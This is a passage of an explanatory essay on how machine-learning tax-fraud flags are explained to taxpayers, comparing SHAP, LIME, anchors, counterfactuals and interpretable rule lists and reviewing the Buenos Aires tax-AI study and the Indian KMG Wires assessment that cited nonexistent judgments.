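- If the address comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, and the costs then raise it by 0.50 to 0.70.

The costs therefore get (0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.35, and the address gets (0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.25. These add up to 0.60, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.70. In effect, SHAP splits the extra 0.30 equally between the two signs.

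For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is any set of inputs other than *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the model's score when it is given only those inputs. The sum covers every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. For the builder, this share is always one half.

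Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive way to split a score among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more.

But the formula does not specify how to score a return when an input is left out. Most models cannot score a return with blanks in it, so the software fills the blanks with values from a comparison group of other taxpayers. The figures of 0.35 and 0.25 assume a group with neither sign. Suppose the authority instead compares the builder with other builders, all of whom rely heavily on subcontractors. The starting score is then 0.30, and the remaining rise of 0.40 is attributed entirely to the address and not to the high costs. If no one in the group shares an address with a failed company, the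 address contributes more than the costs once more than a fifth of the group have high costs.

Both comparisons are reasonable, since the costs are unusual among all taxpayers and the address is unusual among builders. But a builder who hears only about the address has no reason to check the costs. A SHAP explanation is incomplete unless it includes the comparison group.

The software also often fills in each blank as if the inputs were independent, which can create implausible taxpayers, such as a business with no employees and a large payroll. It also cannot try every combination when there are many inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but 87 have more than 10²⁶, so programs take samples or use shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

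### LIME fits a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a return, scores each one with the model, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a short formula that predicts the model's scores by adding up a few weighted inputs, and presents the weights on those inputs as the explanation.

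The builder's return has four possible versions. If each sign removed cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the best-fitting formula gives the costs 0.44 and the address 0.34. If all four versions count equally, the formula gives 0.35 and 0.25, the same as SHAP. The first pair adds up to more than the actual rise of 0.60 because the formula then mainly describes versions close to the builder's own return, where removing either sign makes a big difference to the score. Someone has to choose the weighting, and the builder would not know that this choice affected the answer.

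The formula also can't show that the signs matter most in combination, because it only adds their separate effects. If the authority limits the explanation to one input, LIME will list the costs and omit the address, even though the flag required both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful simple formula may not exist when a model behaves irregularly even near the case in question. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warned against overlooking the uncertainty in how LIME builds its explanations.

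LIME is good at finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a program that sorted internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A tax authority could use LIME in the same way to discover that its model had learned some quirk of old audit files.

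### Anchors give a rule and counterfactuals give a change

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the result, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018), two years after LIME. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the two measures it uses, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same result as the case being explained. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule. The software looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a set precision, such as 95%.

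Suppose that out of 1,000 returns, 100 show high costs, 50 show a shared address and 20 show both. The model flags only those 20.

| Possible rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High costs | 20 of 100, or 20% | 10% |
| Shared address | 20 of 50, or 40% | 5% |
| High costs and shared address | 20 of 20, or 100% | 2% |

The anchor is the rule with both signs, so it includes the combination that LIME's formula missed. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations like LIME's. But an anchor does not show whether the builder scored 0.70 or barely reached 0.50.

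A precise rule for a complicated model may also apply to very few people. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared anchors with a new method on several datasets. Every anchor exceeded 95% precision. With LightGBM, the most complex type of model compared, anchors covered fewer cases than the new method's rules on every dataset where both ran, but were usually more precise. An anchor with ten conditions might do little more than describe the builder, who could not tell from it whether the authority treats similar businesses alike.

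Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested for credit checks, tell people what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and thought explanations could do this without revealing the model's internal logic.

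Without the high costs, the builder's score falls to 0.20, and without the shared address it falls to 0.30. Either change removes the flag, so the two signs count equally in a counterfactual explanation, whereas SHAP ranks the costs first. The counterfactual is more useful to a builder who wants to contest the flag, because it shows that disproving either sign is enough.

It is less clear which change counts as the smallest. Software needs a rule for whether moving a business to a new address is a bigger change than spending €10,000 less on subcontractors. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering people several counterfactuals, but there can be many. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with only 20 inputs. A tax authority would have to choose which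 ones to put in its letter.

### What happens when the record is wrong

Suppose the builder actually paid subcontractors €56,000, or 28% of sales. A clerk typed a €6,000 invoice as €60,000, so the authority's record shows €110,000, or 55%. Sign A is therefore false, and with the correct figure the return would have scored 0.20 and would not have been flagged.

None of the methods would detect this, because they all describe how the model treated the record it received. SHAP would still assign 0.35 to the costs, the anchor would still include them, and the counterfactual would correctly show that lower costs would have avoided the flag. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals describe a system's beliefs and "need not reflect reality". This limitation remains whether an official or a language model turns the result into a letter.

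The explanation can still help the builder find the mistake if it includes the underlying figure. A builder who thinks the subcontractor costs were normal might only be puzzled to read that they were high, but would know which records to send if the authority stated that it had recorded payments of €110,000.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Differences in the exact numbers worried them less than disagreement about which inputs mattered most, how they ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

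The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. One test used a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a US system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs, and possibly when the model was more complex, which is discouraging for fraud detection. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images.

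Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with or study machine learning. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The builder can accept both that the costs contributed more to the score and that removing either sign would lift the flag. But a tax office will probably send only one explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This would make it easier to choose which explanation to send, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

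Bordt and colleagues trained one model to classify breast cancer data with 96% accuracy and another of the same type on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. An official therefore cannot conclude from a plausible SHAP chart that the model works.

### When the authority and the taxpayer are opponents

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a dishonest organisation could hide discrimination from these tools. The researchers built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race or sex but were designed to look harmless under examination. LIME and SHAP often attributed the decisions to irrelevant inputs instead. Both tools examine a model by feeding it artificial cases, which can differ noticeably from real ones, and the deception exploited that difference. LIME was more vulnerable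 than SHAP.

A tax authority is unlikely to go to such lengths, though a software supplier trying to protect a contract might. Bordt and colleagues argue that an organisation can mislead people without any such trick. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision. Their argument runs as follows:

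1. A complicated model usually has no single true reason for a result, so several explanations can be equally defensible.
2. The organisation chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation.
3. In an adversarial setting, the organisation benefits from choosing an explanation that is hard to challenge.
4. Nobody can prove that it chose the wrong one, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

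The second step has good experimental support. Bordt and colleagues trained two different types of model that agreed on 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. The builder's case also supports it, because an authority that suspected an error in its cost records could compare the builder only with other builders and truthfully report that the address accounted for the whole rise.

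The first step needs a qualification, because the argument applies more to rankings of causes than to specific claims about what the model would do. The builder's model has no single true division of credit between the signs, but removing either one clears the flag. If an authority reported otherwise, anyone with access to the model could prove it wrong.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who has enough access to check the explanations should ignore them and test the model directly. The examiner could, for instance, submit thousands of returns that differ only in the owner's nationality and compare the scores. This is good advice for an examiner, but the builder cannot run such a test.

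*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that explanations can nevertheless save an examiner work. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, the nearest counterfactual changes every input the model uses and no others. One truthful answer from the organisation therefore reveals whether the model uses nationality, while random tests might require many attempts. Anchors may not reduce the number of tests in the worst case, though in experiments they usually did. The result on counterfactuals depends on an honest answer and a linear model, and the builder's model is not linear, because its two signs reinforce each other.

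*SHLIME* (2025) looks for a way to defend LIME and SHAP against the kind of deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. A better defence would make deliberate concealment harder, but the authority would still choose the comparison group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that after-the-fact methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. They also cite evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minorities, who may have the most reason to ask for them.

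### Explaining fraud models at banks and in company networks

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, consider which explanation methods suit a card-fraud model at a European bank. The model combines 250 decision trees and uses 87 inputs to score about 4.2 million payments a day, of which roughly 0.08% are fraudulent. In testing, it caught 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. At those rates, it would flag about 3,900 payments a day, including more than 1,100 legitimate ones.

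They recommend running SHAP on every payment, because it takes under 50 milliseconds and helps developers monitor the model. They would reserve counterfactuals for disputes and for payments under review by an analyst. A customer might learn, for example, that the bank would not have blocked a payment under £120 in the country where the customer lives. Once a week, the bank would fit a decision tree to the model's outputs to give auditors a readable summary.

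A tax authority could sensibly copy the practice of matching the method to the reader. But the researchers based their recommendations on ratings they assigned themselves, drawing on earlier literature. They did not measure whether customers or auditors did better with one method than another. The weekly tree, which gets the top rating for compliance, also only approximates the real model, so an auditor who read nothing else could miss the cases where the two differ.

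Tax fraud often involves several companies, so some models score a business partly by its connections to others through owners, addresses or invoices. Popoola and Sheppard list explanation methods designed for models of networks. These methods explain a result by identifying the parts of the network that influenced it or the changes that would have altered it. Such a method might identify the builder's link to the company that closed owing VAT.

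That link could be innocent if the address belongs to an accountant who lets 200 clients register there. The builder could explain this, but only after learning which address caused the problem. The builder would find it harder to respond if the suspicion came from a supplier's supplier, a company the builder may never have heard of. Tax secrecy may also prevent the authority from naming that company. The authority could at least disclose the type of link and let a judge see the rest.

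### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations should stop using these methods to defend opaque models in important decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should build interpretable models in the first place. For the builder, a rule list could be very short:

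- If subcontractor costs exceed half of sales and the business shares an address with a company that closed owing VAT, flag the return.
- Otherwise, do not flag it.

This gives the same flags as the original model. A small decision tree that checks the costs and then the address could also reproduce the four scores in the table. Neither needs a comparison group or a second formula to explain it, because its own rules show how it reaches each result.

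Rudin's best-known example replaces COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model that has three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It was as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Software found those rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

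share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. This kind of search can be extremely slow, but it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must always be opaque to be accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as they usually are on a tax return. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did, because it helped her team find and correct problems in the data.

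She also argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. Even an explanation that predicts the model's results well can give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation of a tax model could similarly list foreign birthplace as a factor when the model didn't use it, or omit it when the model did.

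Long lists of inputs are also more likely to contain errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The builder's mistyped invoice would be much easier to find among two inputs than among 130. An official who can read the model also knows what it leaves out. If the builder used more subcontractors only because two employees had left, the official could see that the model had no input for this.

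Rudin proposes that, for certain important decisions, opaque models should be banned when an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Tax authorities could adopt the weaker version without giving up any tool, and courts would learn how much accuracy an authority gains by using an opaque model.

### Objections to interpretable models

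The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often perform best on large modern datasets, and tax authorities give the same reason for preferring them. Rudin's examples come mostly from criminal justice, health care and energy, and a model with three rules is unlikely to detect a fraud spread across millions of invoices. A less accurate model also harms honest people. If the share of audits that find an error fell from 60% to 55%, every 10,000 audits would include 500 more taxpayers who had done nothing wrong. But this objection holds only if the interpretable model is measurably less accurate, and an authority that has never built a good one does not know whether it would be.

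Another objection is that fraudsters could learn a short list of rules and avoid triggering them. Rudin answers that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. With a well-designed credit score, for example, people raise their score by becoming more creditworthy. This answer is weaker for tax, because most warning signs are indirect evidence of fraud. A dishonest builder could register a new address and keep hiding income. But inspectors can still read a model that is kept from the public, as GAO did with the IRS's 44 scoring rules.

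Interpretable models also take more skill and time to build, as Rudin admits, and many organisations lack analysts with that skill. She considers the extra effort worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

People who can read a model may still miss what is wrong with it. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that even a fully transparent model can hide bias in correlated inputs, such as an address that many migrant workers share. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties are opponents.

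Readable rules are most useful to a taxpayer when they come directly from the law. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes an explanation tool built for the Dutch tax authority's system for calculating tax interest. If someone asks why they owe interest, a support worker can see the rule that applied, a link to the statute, and the facts that met the rule's conditions, such as a late payment. This comes close to a justification, because the taxpayer can dispute the payment date or the reading of the law. The builder's two-line rule list is just as easy to read, but no statute makes a shared address or heavy use of subcontractors a reason to owe more tax.

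## The Buenos Aires test of explanation methods on tax fraud cases

The explanation methods were easy to compare on the builder's two-sign model, but real tax records are much messier. Górski and colleagues tested the methods on fraud cases from the Buenos Aires city tax authority. They built nine fraud-detection models, produced eight kinds of explanation, and had two lawyers on the team grade the explanations. The lawyers gave the highest grade to the explanation of the least accurate model.

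### What the tax authority recorded

The authority provided 6,465 cases and had labelled 612 of them, or 9.5%, as fraud. They concern the city's gross turnover tax, which businesses pay on their revenue. Górski and Tyliński (2023), in *Exploring Explanation Methods in Tax AI*, describe them as restaurant data for 2021. Each case consists of yes-or-no facts. Two of the nine facts had the same value in every case and could not help predict anything, which left seven:

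- whether purchases failed to match sales;
- whether purchases and labour costs failed to match sales;
- whether labour costs failed to match net sales;
- whether the business had filed a form called F931, which means that it had employees;
- whether it had misreported employees' working hours;
- whether it had declared an incorrect proportional share;
- whether it had deducted more withheld tax than the collection agent had declared.

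About half the cases lacked at least one of these facts. The researchers coded a missing fact as a third possible value because they found that its absence was informative.

The authority labelled a case as fraud if its own figure for the quarter's tax base differed from the declared one by more than 10%. A restaurant could exceed that threshold because it hid cash or because it lost a folder of receipts. Even a perfect model would therefore have detected only discrepancies in the tax base, and a fraud penalty usually also requires some kind of fault.

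Some of the seven facts could support a tax bill, though having employees is not evidence of anything. The local Fiscal Code lets the authority estimate tax from indicators such as purchases, wages, rent and the owner's standard of living, so a mismatch between labour costs and sales is a lawful starting point. But the yes-or-no format leaves out the amounts, so an owner who learns only that labour costs fail to match net sales cannot check this without knowing both figures and how big a difference counts as a mismatch.

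The data were also noisy. Most rows either repeated another row exactly or differed from it only in the fraud label. If ten restaurants have the same seven values and three committed fraud, a model has to give all ten the same prediction, so at most seven predictions can be correct. The seven honest owners would also get the same explanation as the three who committed fraud. The researchers asked the authority to add more features.

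To protect privacy, the team trained its models on synthetic cases instead of real ones. It generated them with a normalizing flow, an algorithm that learns the statistical pattern in a dataset and creates artificial cases that resemble it. Of the 1,300 synthetic cases, 301 (23%) were fraudulent, more than twice the rate in the real data.

### How well the models found fraud

People can read some of the nine models, such as logistic regression, a decision tree and a Bayesian rule list, a sequence of if-then rules that each have a probability of fraud. Others were opaque, such as a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Average accuracy ranged from 31% for the rule list to 66% for XGBoost and the neural network. The researchers did not try to maximize accuracy, because they only needed models to explain.

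The calculations in the rest of this subsection are based on the paper's printed results but do not appear in the paper. Those results cover 195 test cases, 45 of them frauds. A program that always answered "no fraud" would be right in 150 of the 195 cases, or 77%. Every model was less accurate than that, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

Such a program would also be useless, since it would never find a fraud, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge these models. XGBoost flagged 30 of the 45 frauds and wrongly flagged 51 of the 150 other cases. In the test, then, 30 of its 81 flags were right, or 37%. Fraud was rarer among the real cases, which makes a flag less reliable. If XGBoost kept the same two rates when 9.5% of cases were fraudulent, the share of correct flags would be:

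(0.667 × 0.095) ÷ (0.667 × 0.095 + 0.34 × 0.905) = 0.17

Across all 6,465 cases, XGBoost would flag roughly 2,400 restaurants. About one in six of these would meet the authority's definition of fraud, and nearly 2,000 would not. The model would also miss about 200 of the 612 restaurants that met the definition.

| Model | Frauds flagged, of 45 | Others flagged, of 150 | Share of flags that would be right at a 9.5% fraud rate |
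|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 30 | 51 | 17% |
| Neural network | 24 | 45 | 16% |
| Bayesian rule list | 43 | 132 | 10% |
| Flagging every case | 45 | 150 | 9.5% |

For choosing whom to audit, 17% is a real improvement on the 9.5% that inspectors would find by picking restaurants at random. Górski and colleagues think that data like these are better suited to selecting cases than to deciding whether someone committed fraud. A flag that is wrong five times out of six would be worthless as the basis for an accusation. An inspector would learn almost nothing from a flag from the rule list, because the list flagged 175 of the 195 cases.

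The rates might differ for real cases, since the models learned from synthetic ones and nobody has reported testing them on new real cases. Better data could also raise the rates considerably.

### How two lawyers graded the explanations

The graders were Błażej Kuźniacki and Marco Almada, who had earlier argued, with colleagues, for a minimum legal standard for explainable tax AI. They graded from the taxpayer's point of view, using two criteria. Comprehensibility is whether a taxpayer can understand the output without an AI expert's help. Assessability is how far the output helps someone contest the result, for example by identifying a factor that deserves a closer look.

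On each criterion, one plus sign meant considerable limitations, two meant some virtues and three meant a very positive assessment. The table shows the sum of the two grades, so totals can range from two to six. The first five explanations describe the neural network, and the last three come from models that people can read directly.

| Explanation | Total, out of 6 | The lawyers' main reason |
|---|---|---|
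| LIME | 5 | Shows the probability and the main factors at a glance |
| SHAP, for one case | 4 | Its picture of factors pushing against each other is unintuitive |
| SHAP, averaged over all cases | 3 | Factors are easy to compare but may not matter in a particular case |
| Anchor | 3 | Gives a rule to argue about in court, though the rule can be hard to follow |
| Counterfactuals | 3 | Close to how people explain things, but confusing when missing data changes the result |
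| Bayesian rule list | 6 | A taxpayer can check both the whole system and their own case |
| Decision tree built from the neural network | 5 | Easy in principle, but real trees grow too large to follow |
| Logistic regression weights | 2 | Of little use without mathematical training or an expert |

LIME did best among the methods applied to the neural network, but Górski and colleagues concluded that it was slightly too hard to understand for direct use in tax decisions. They suggested combining it with clearer counterfactuals. They thought the rule list was the best way to make tax AI explainable to taxpayers.

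The researchers call the grades a rule of thumb. Two lawyers who helped write the paper assigned them, and no taxpayers, judges or tax inspectors took part. A restaurant owner might well find LIME's chart harder to read than a tax lawyer would. The grades are still useful because the paper includes the reason for each one and the explanations themselves, so readers can compare them.

### What the explanations say about one restaurant

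Most of the printed explanations concern one arbitrarily chosen restaurant, which the neural network flagged as fraud, matching its label in the data. The restaurant had employees, its labour costs did not match its net sales, and it had declared an incorrect share. There was no information on whether its purchases matched its sales. The other three facts showed no problems.

The LIME explanation showed a 51% probability of fraud, but the neural network's probabilities ran too high. In the printed test results, only 24 of the 69 cases it flagged were frauds, or 35%. An owner could easily misread the 51% as meaning that fraud was slightly more likely than not. Even a reliable 51% would fall well short of the clear and convincing evidence that the US tax authority needs for a civil fraud penalty.

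SHAP attributed the flag to six of the seven facts, including the three clean ones. An official who based a letter on this explanation would have to tell the owner that the restaurant looked more suspicious because it had reported working hours properly, had not deducted too much and had no mismatch between sales and the combined figure for purchases and labour. This may accurately describe the network, but no tax official could give it as a reason for a decision.

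The logistic regression model shows a similar oddity more clearly. Deducting too much withheld tax lowers the odds of a fraud prediction by 56%, and not doing so raises them by 60%. This may be because the label counts only gaps in the tax base, so a restaurant that cheats through its deductions might declare its turnover accurately and count as honest. Having employees also lowers the odds of a fraud prediction in the regression, whereas LIME listed it as one of the two main reasons for the neural network's flag. An owner with staff would therefore get opposite explanations of the same fact, depending on which model the authority had chosen.

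The regression table could also mislead a careful reader, because the column headed "Probability change" lists changes in odds. The largest is an 88% increase when labour costs do not match net sales. For a restaurant with a 10% chance of being flagged as fraudulent, that increase would raise the chance to about 17%, but a reader who took the heading literally might add 88 to 10 and get 98%.

The anchor for the sample restaurant has five conditions: no excess deductions, no mismatch on the combined figure, an incorrect share, employees on the books, and labour costs that do not match net sales. Only the incorrect share and the labour cost mismatch are irregularities. The researchers had trouble generating any anchors because noise in the data left cases close to the line between fraud and no fraud.

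The counterfactuals are the strangest. The paper lists three sets of changes that would have cleared the restaurant:

1. it declares the correct share, and its sales also stop matching its purchases and labour costs;
2. it has no employees on file, and the information about their working hours is missing;
3. the information about its deductions is missing.

The first corrects one irregularity but adds another. The third clears the restaurant by removing a clean record. An owner who acted on it would have to discard documents that businesses are generally expected to keep under tax law, and an adviser who recommended it could also get into trouble. Neither explanation gives the owner a sensible way to contest the flag or do better next time.

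Software that searches for small changes can propose ones that make no sense for a taxpayer. In slides on customs fraud, Brughmans gives an example in which the model would have cleared a shipment if its bananas from Colombia had been avocados from the United States. Programmers can rule out some absurd changes by preventing the software from adding an irregularity or deleting a record. But these counterfactuals also reveal a fault in the fraud model, and filtering them out would hide it from the taxpayer without correcting it. The model should not treat missing information about deductions as a reason to clear someone with a clean record.

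### A readable rule list for a bad model

The Bayesian rule list got full marks. The software checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits the case. The first rule covers restaurants that misreported working hours and whose sales do not match their purchases and labour costs, and it gives them a 22.4% probability of fraud. Seven more rules follow, and a restaurant that matches none of the eight gets 98.1%.

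The sample restaurant matches none of the rules, so the rule list gives it a 98.1% probability of fraud. LIME's account of the neural network gives it 51%. A restaurant with employees and a clean record on everything else would also match no rule and get 98.1%. One with two serious irregularities would get 22.4%.

The list may have been misprinted. Its seventh and eighth rules have the same conditions as its fifth and sixth but different probabilities, so no case could reach them, and some labels are probably missing. But a misprint would not explain the test results, where the list wrongly flagged 132 of the 150 cases that were not fraud. Reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy from 31% to 69%, higher than the average for any of the nine models, but the reversed list would have caught only two of the 45 frauds.

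So a clear explanation can describe a bad model. In this study, the lawyers assessed whether a taxpayer could follow and use the rules, and the test measured whether the rules detected fraud, so a high grade for one is not evidence of the other.

The high grade is still defensible because the list is readable. A taxpayer's lawyer could show a judge within minutes that it treats a clean record as near-certain proof of fraud, while an expert might need weeks to find the same fault in a neural network. Górski and colleagues make this point in general terms when they recommend rule lists for taxpayers who need to challenge arbitrary results. The grade does not justify using this particular list, and the researchers never proposed doing so.

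People may trust a rule because they can read it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on a system's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. An inspector with a backlog may see a clear rule and a figure of 98.1% and never ask how often the rule list is right. A tax authority that shows its staff a rule list should therefore print the list's error rate next to it.

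The study gives only limited support to Rudin's argument for interpretable models. The decision tree built from the neural network was 65% accurate, almost the same as the network, and the researchers see little reason to use an opaque model when a readable one does as well. But both models were less accurate than always predicting "no fraud", so their similar accuracy does not show how they would compare on better data. The researchers also see no general duty to choose the readable model when the tool only helps officials decide whom to examine.

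### The criterion that the lawyers left out

The method the lawyers adapted has a third criterion, fidelity, which is whether an explanation matches how the model works. Kuzniacki and Almada (2023) listed it with the other two in a conference presentation. The study left fidelity out partly because a tax authority and a taxpayer are opponents, so a test would have to allow for manipulation, and research on how to do that was at an early stage. The other reason was that official secrecy could give an authority more room to manipulate its explanations.

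These are good reasons for not certifying an explanation as honest in a real dispute, but weaker ones for skipping the test in a laboratory where the researchers had built the model themselves. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a standard technique of hiding the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. For the sample restaurant, this would mean hiding the labour cost mismatch and the existence of employees and checking whether the neural network still predicted fraud.

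Judging by the values listed for the logistic regression, five of the seven facts could take three values and the other two could take two, which allows 3⁵ × 2² = 972 cases. That may have been few enough for the researchers to run every case through the neural network and compare every answer with every explanation. A tax authority could in principle do the same with any model that has so few inputs, and give the full table of results to a court.

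The rule list is perfectly faithful because it is itself the model, but it was still wrong about most restaurants. A taxpayer needs a readable, faithful explanation and evidence that the model is accurate.

Research on fraud detection more often leaves the explanations untested. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of payment fraud, cites a finding that over 80% of studies in the field treat good predictions as a substitute for testing explanations. Górski and colleagues at least asked whether the people who receive the software's output could use it.

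### Later studies with more judges

Two later studies showed explanations to people who had not helped to write the paper. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts about a hypothetical bank that used a model to refuse loans. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts saw SHAP explanations of the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for individual cases: SHAP, counterfactuals, and rules produced by a method called LORE.

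Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Opinions on the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the alternatives, so the two Buenos Aires graders' strong preference for rules may not be typical of lawyers. A small majority thought that counterfactuals would let a customer contest a refusal, but not that they would let anyone check whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert pointed out that a customer could at least use them to check that the bank had entered the data correctly.

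Each expert judged one customer whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and another whom it had rated wrongly. Whether the rating was correct had no particular effect on their answers. This is legally reasonable, since someone with a bad credit history has as much right to an explanation as anyone else. It also fits the Buenos Aires result, because judging whether an explanation is adequate is different from judging whether the decision is correct.

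*Understanding Provenance* (2026), a preprint from the company Epalea, is closer to tax work. Twenty-five experts judged five predictions of tax compliance risk, with explanations that showed the chain of evidence, the weight and credibility of each source, and how uncertain the result was. Their ratings averaged 3.34 for understanding and 3.38 for trust on a five-point scale. They accepted 80% of the confident, correct predictions and 72% to 80% of the borderline or mixed ones.

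The preprint interprets the lower figures as a sign that the experts became suitably cautious. But 25 people judged each case, so the gap between 80% and 72% is two people. The study measured understanding and trust but not fidelity. Showing the source of each piece of evidence is still promising for tax cases, because a taxpayer can dispute a source more easily than a weight.

### Rewriting the outputs in plain language

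The lawyers on the Buenos Aires team found both the explanation methods' outputs and the workings of the readable models "hard to approach and incomprehensible", so the technical researchers wrote a plain-language description of each one in discussion with them. The grades may partly reflect those descriptions, and a tax authority that sent out only the charts might do worse. Several experts whom State and colleagues consulted also wanted ordinary text instead of plots.

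Some of the descriptions introduced new problems. The description of the anchor states that the restaurant "did not have undeclared sales" and, later in the same sentence, that it "had underdeclared sales". This happened because the authority had used "underdeclared sales" for several different mismatches. That wording also presents underdeclaration as a fact, although the authority would have to prove it.

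The sample record shows that the restaurant declared an incorrect share and had no missing labour cost data. The paper's description of the decision tree reverses both facts. An owner who received that description would look for labour records that the authority already had, and would have no reason to defend the declared share, which was one of the two actual irregularities on file. The paper's discussion of the counterfactuals also describes changes that are not in its table.

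## Reasons written by language models, with disputes from India and Britain

The Buenos Aires researchers wrote their plain-language descriptions themselves and still made mistakes. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write such descriptions in seconds and can also draft the full legal reasons for a tax decision. It builds a text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, so it is very good at producing text that reads like a tax order. The duty to give reasons also requires that the facts and law in the order be real and that the reasons be the authority's own.

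### Three judgments that nobody could find

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of ₹30.9 million for the 2023–24 assessment year. On 27 March 2025 the tax department assessed its income at ₹279.1 million, about nine times as much.

The assessment came from India's faceless system, in which taxpayers deal with the department largely online and don't know which officer has their case. The aim was to reduce bribery and harassment by removing personal contact. An officer still decides the case and is responsible for the order, but the taxpayer can't ring that officer to ask where a figure came from.

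The officer had made two additions to the company's income. One was ₹21.6 million for purchases from a metal supplier, mainly on the grounds that the supplier had not answered a letter from the department. The supplier had in fact answered on 8 March, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns.

The other addition, ₹226.6 million, was the peak balance of loans from the company's directors, meaning the most that the company owed them at any point in the year. The officer included the opening balance. For example, if directors have already lent ₹200 million when the year begins and lend another ₹30 million during it, the peak is ₹230 million, though only ₹30 million is new. KMG Wires argued that several Indian high courts do not allow the opening balance to be included. The officer had cited three judgments to support including it, but none of them exists.

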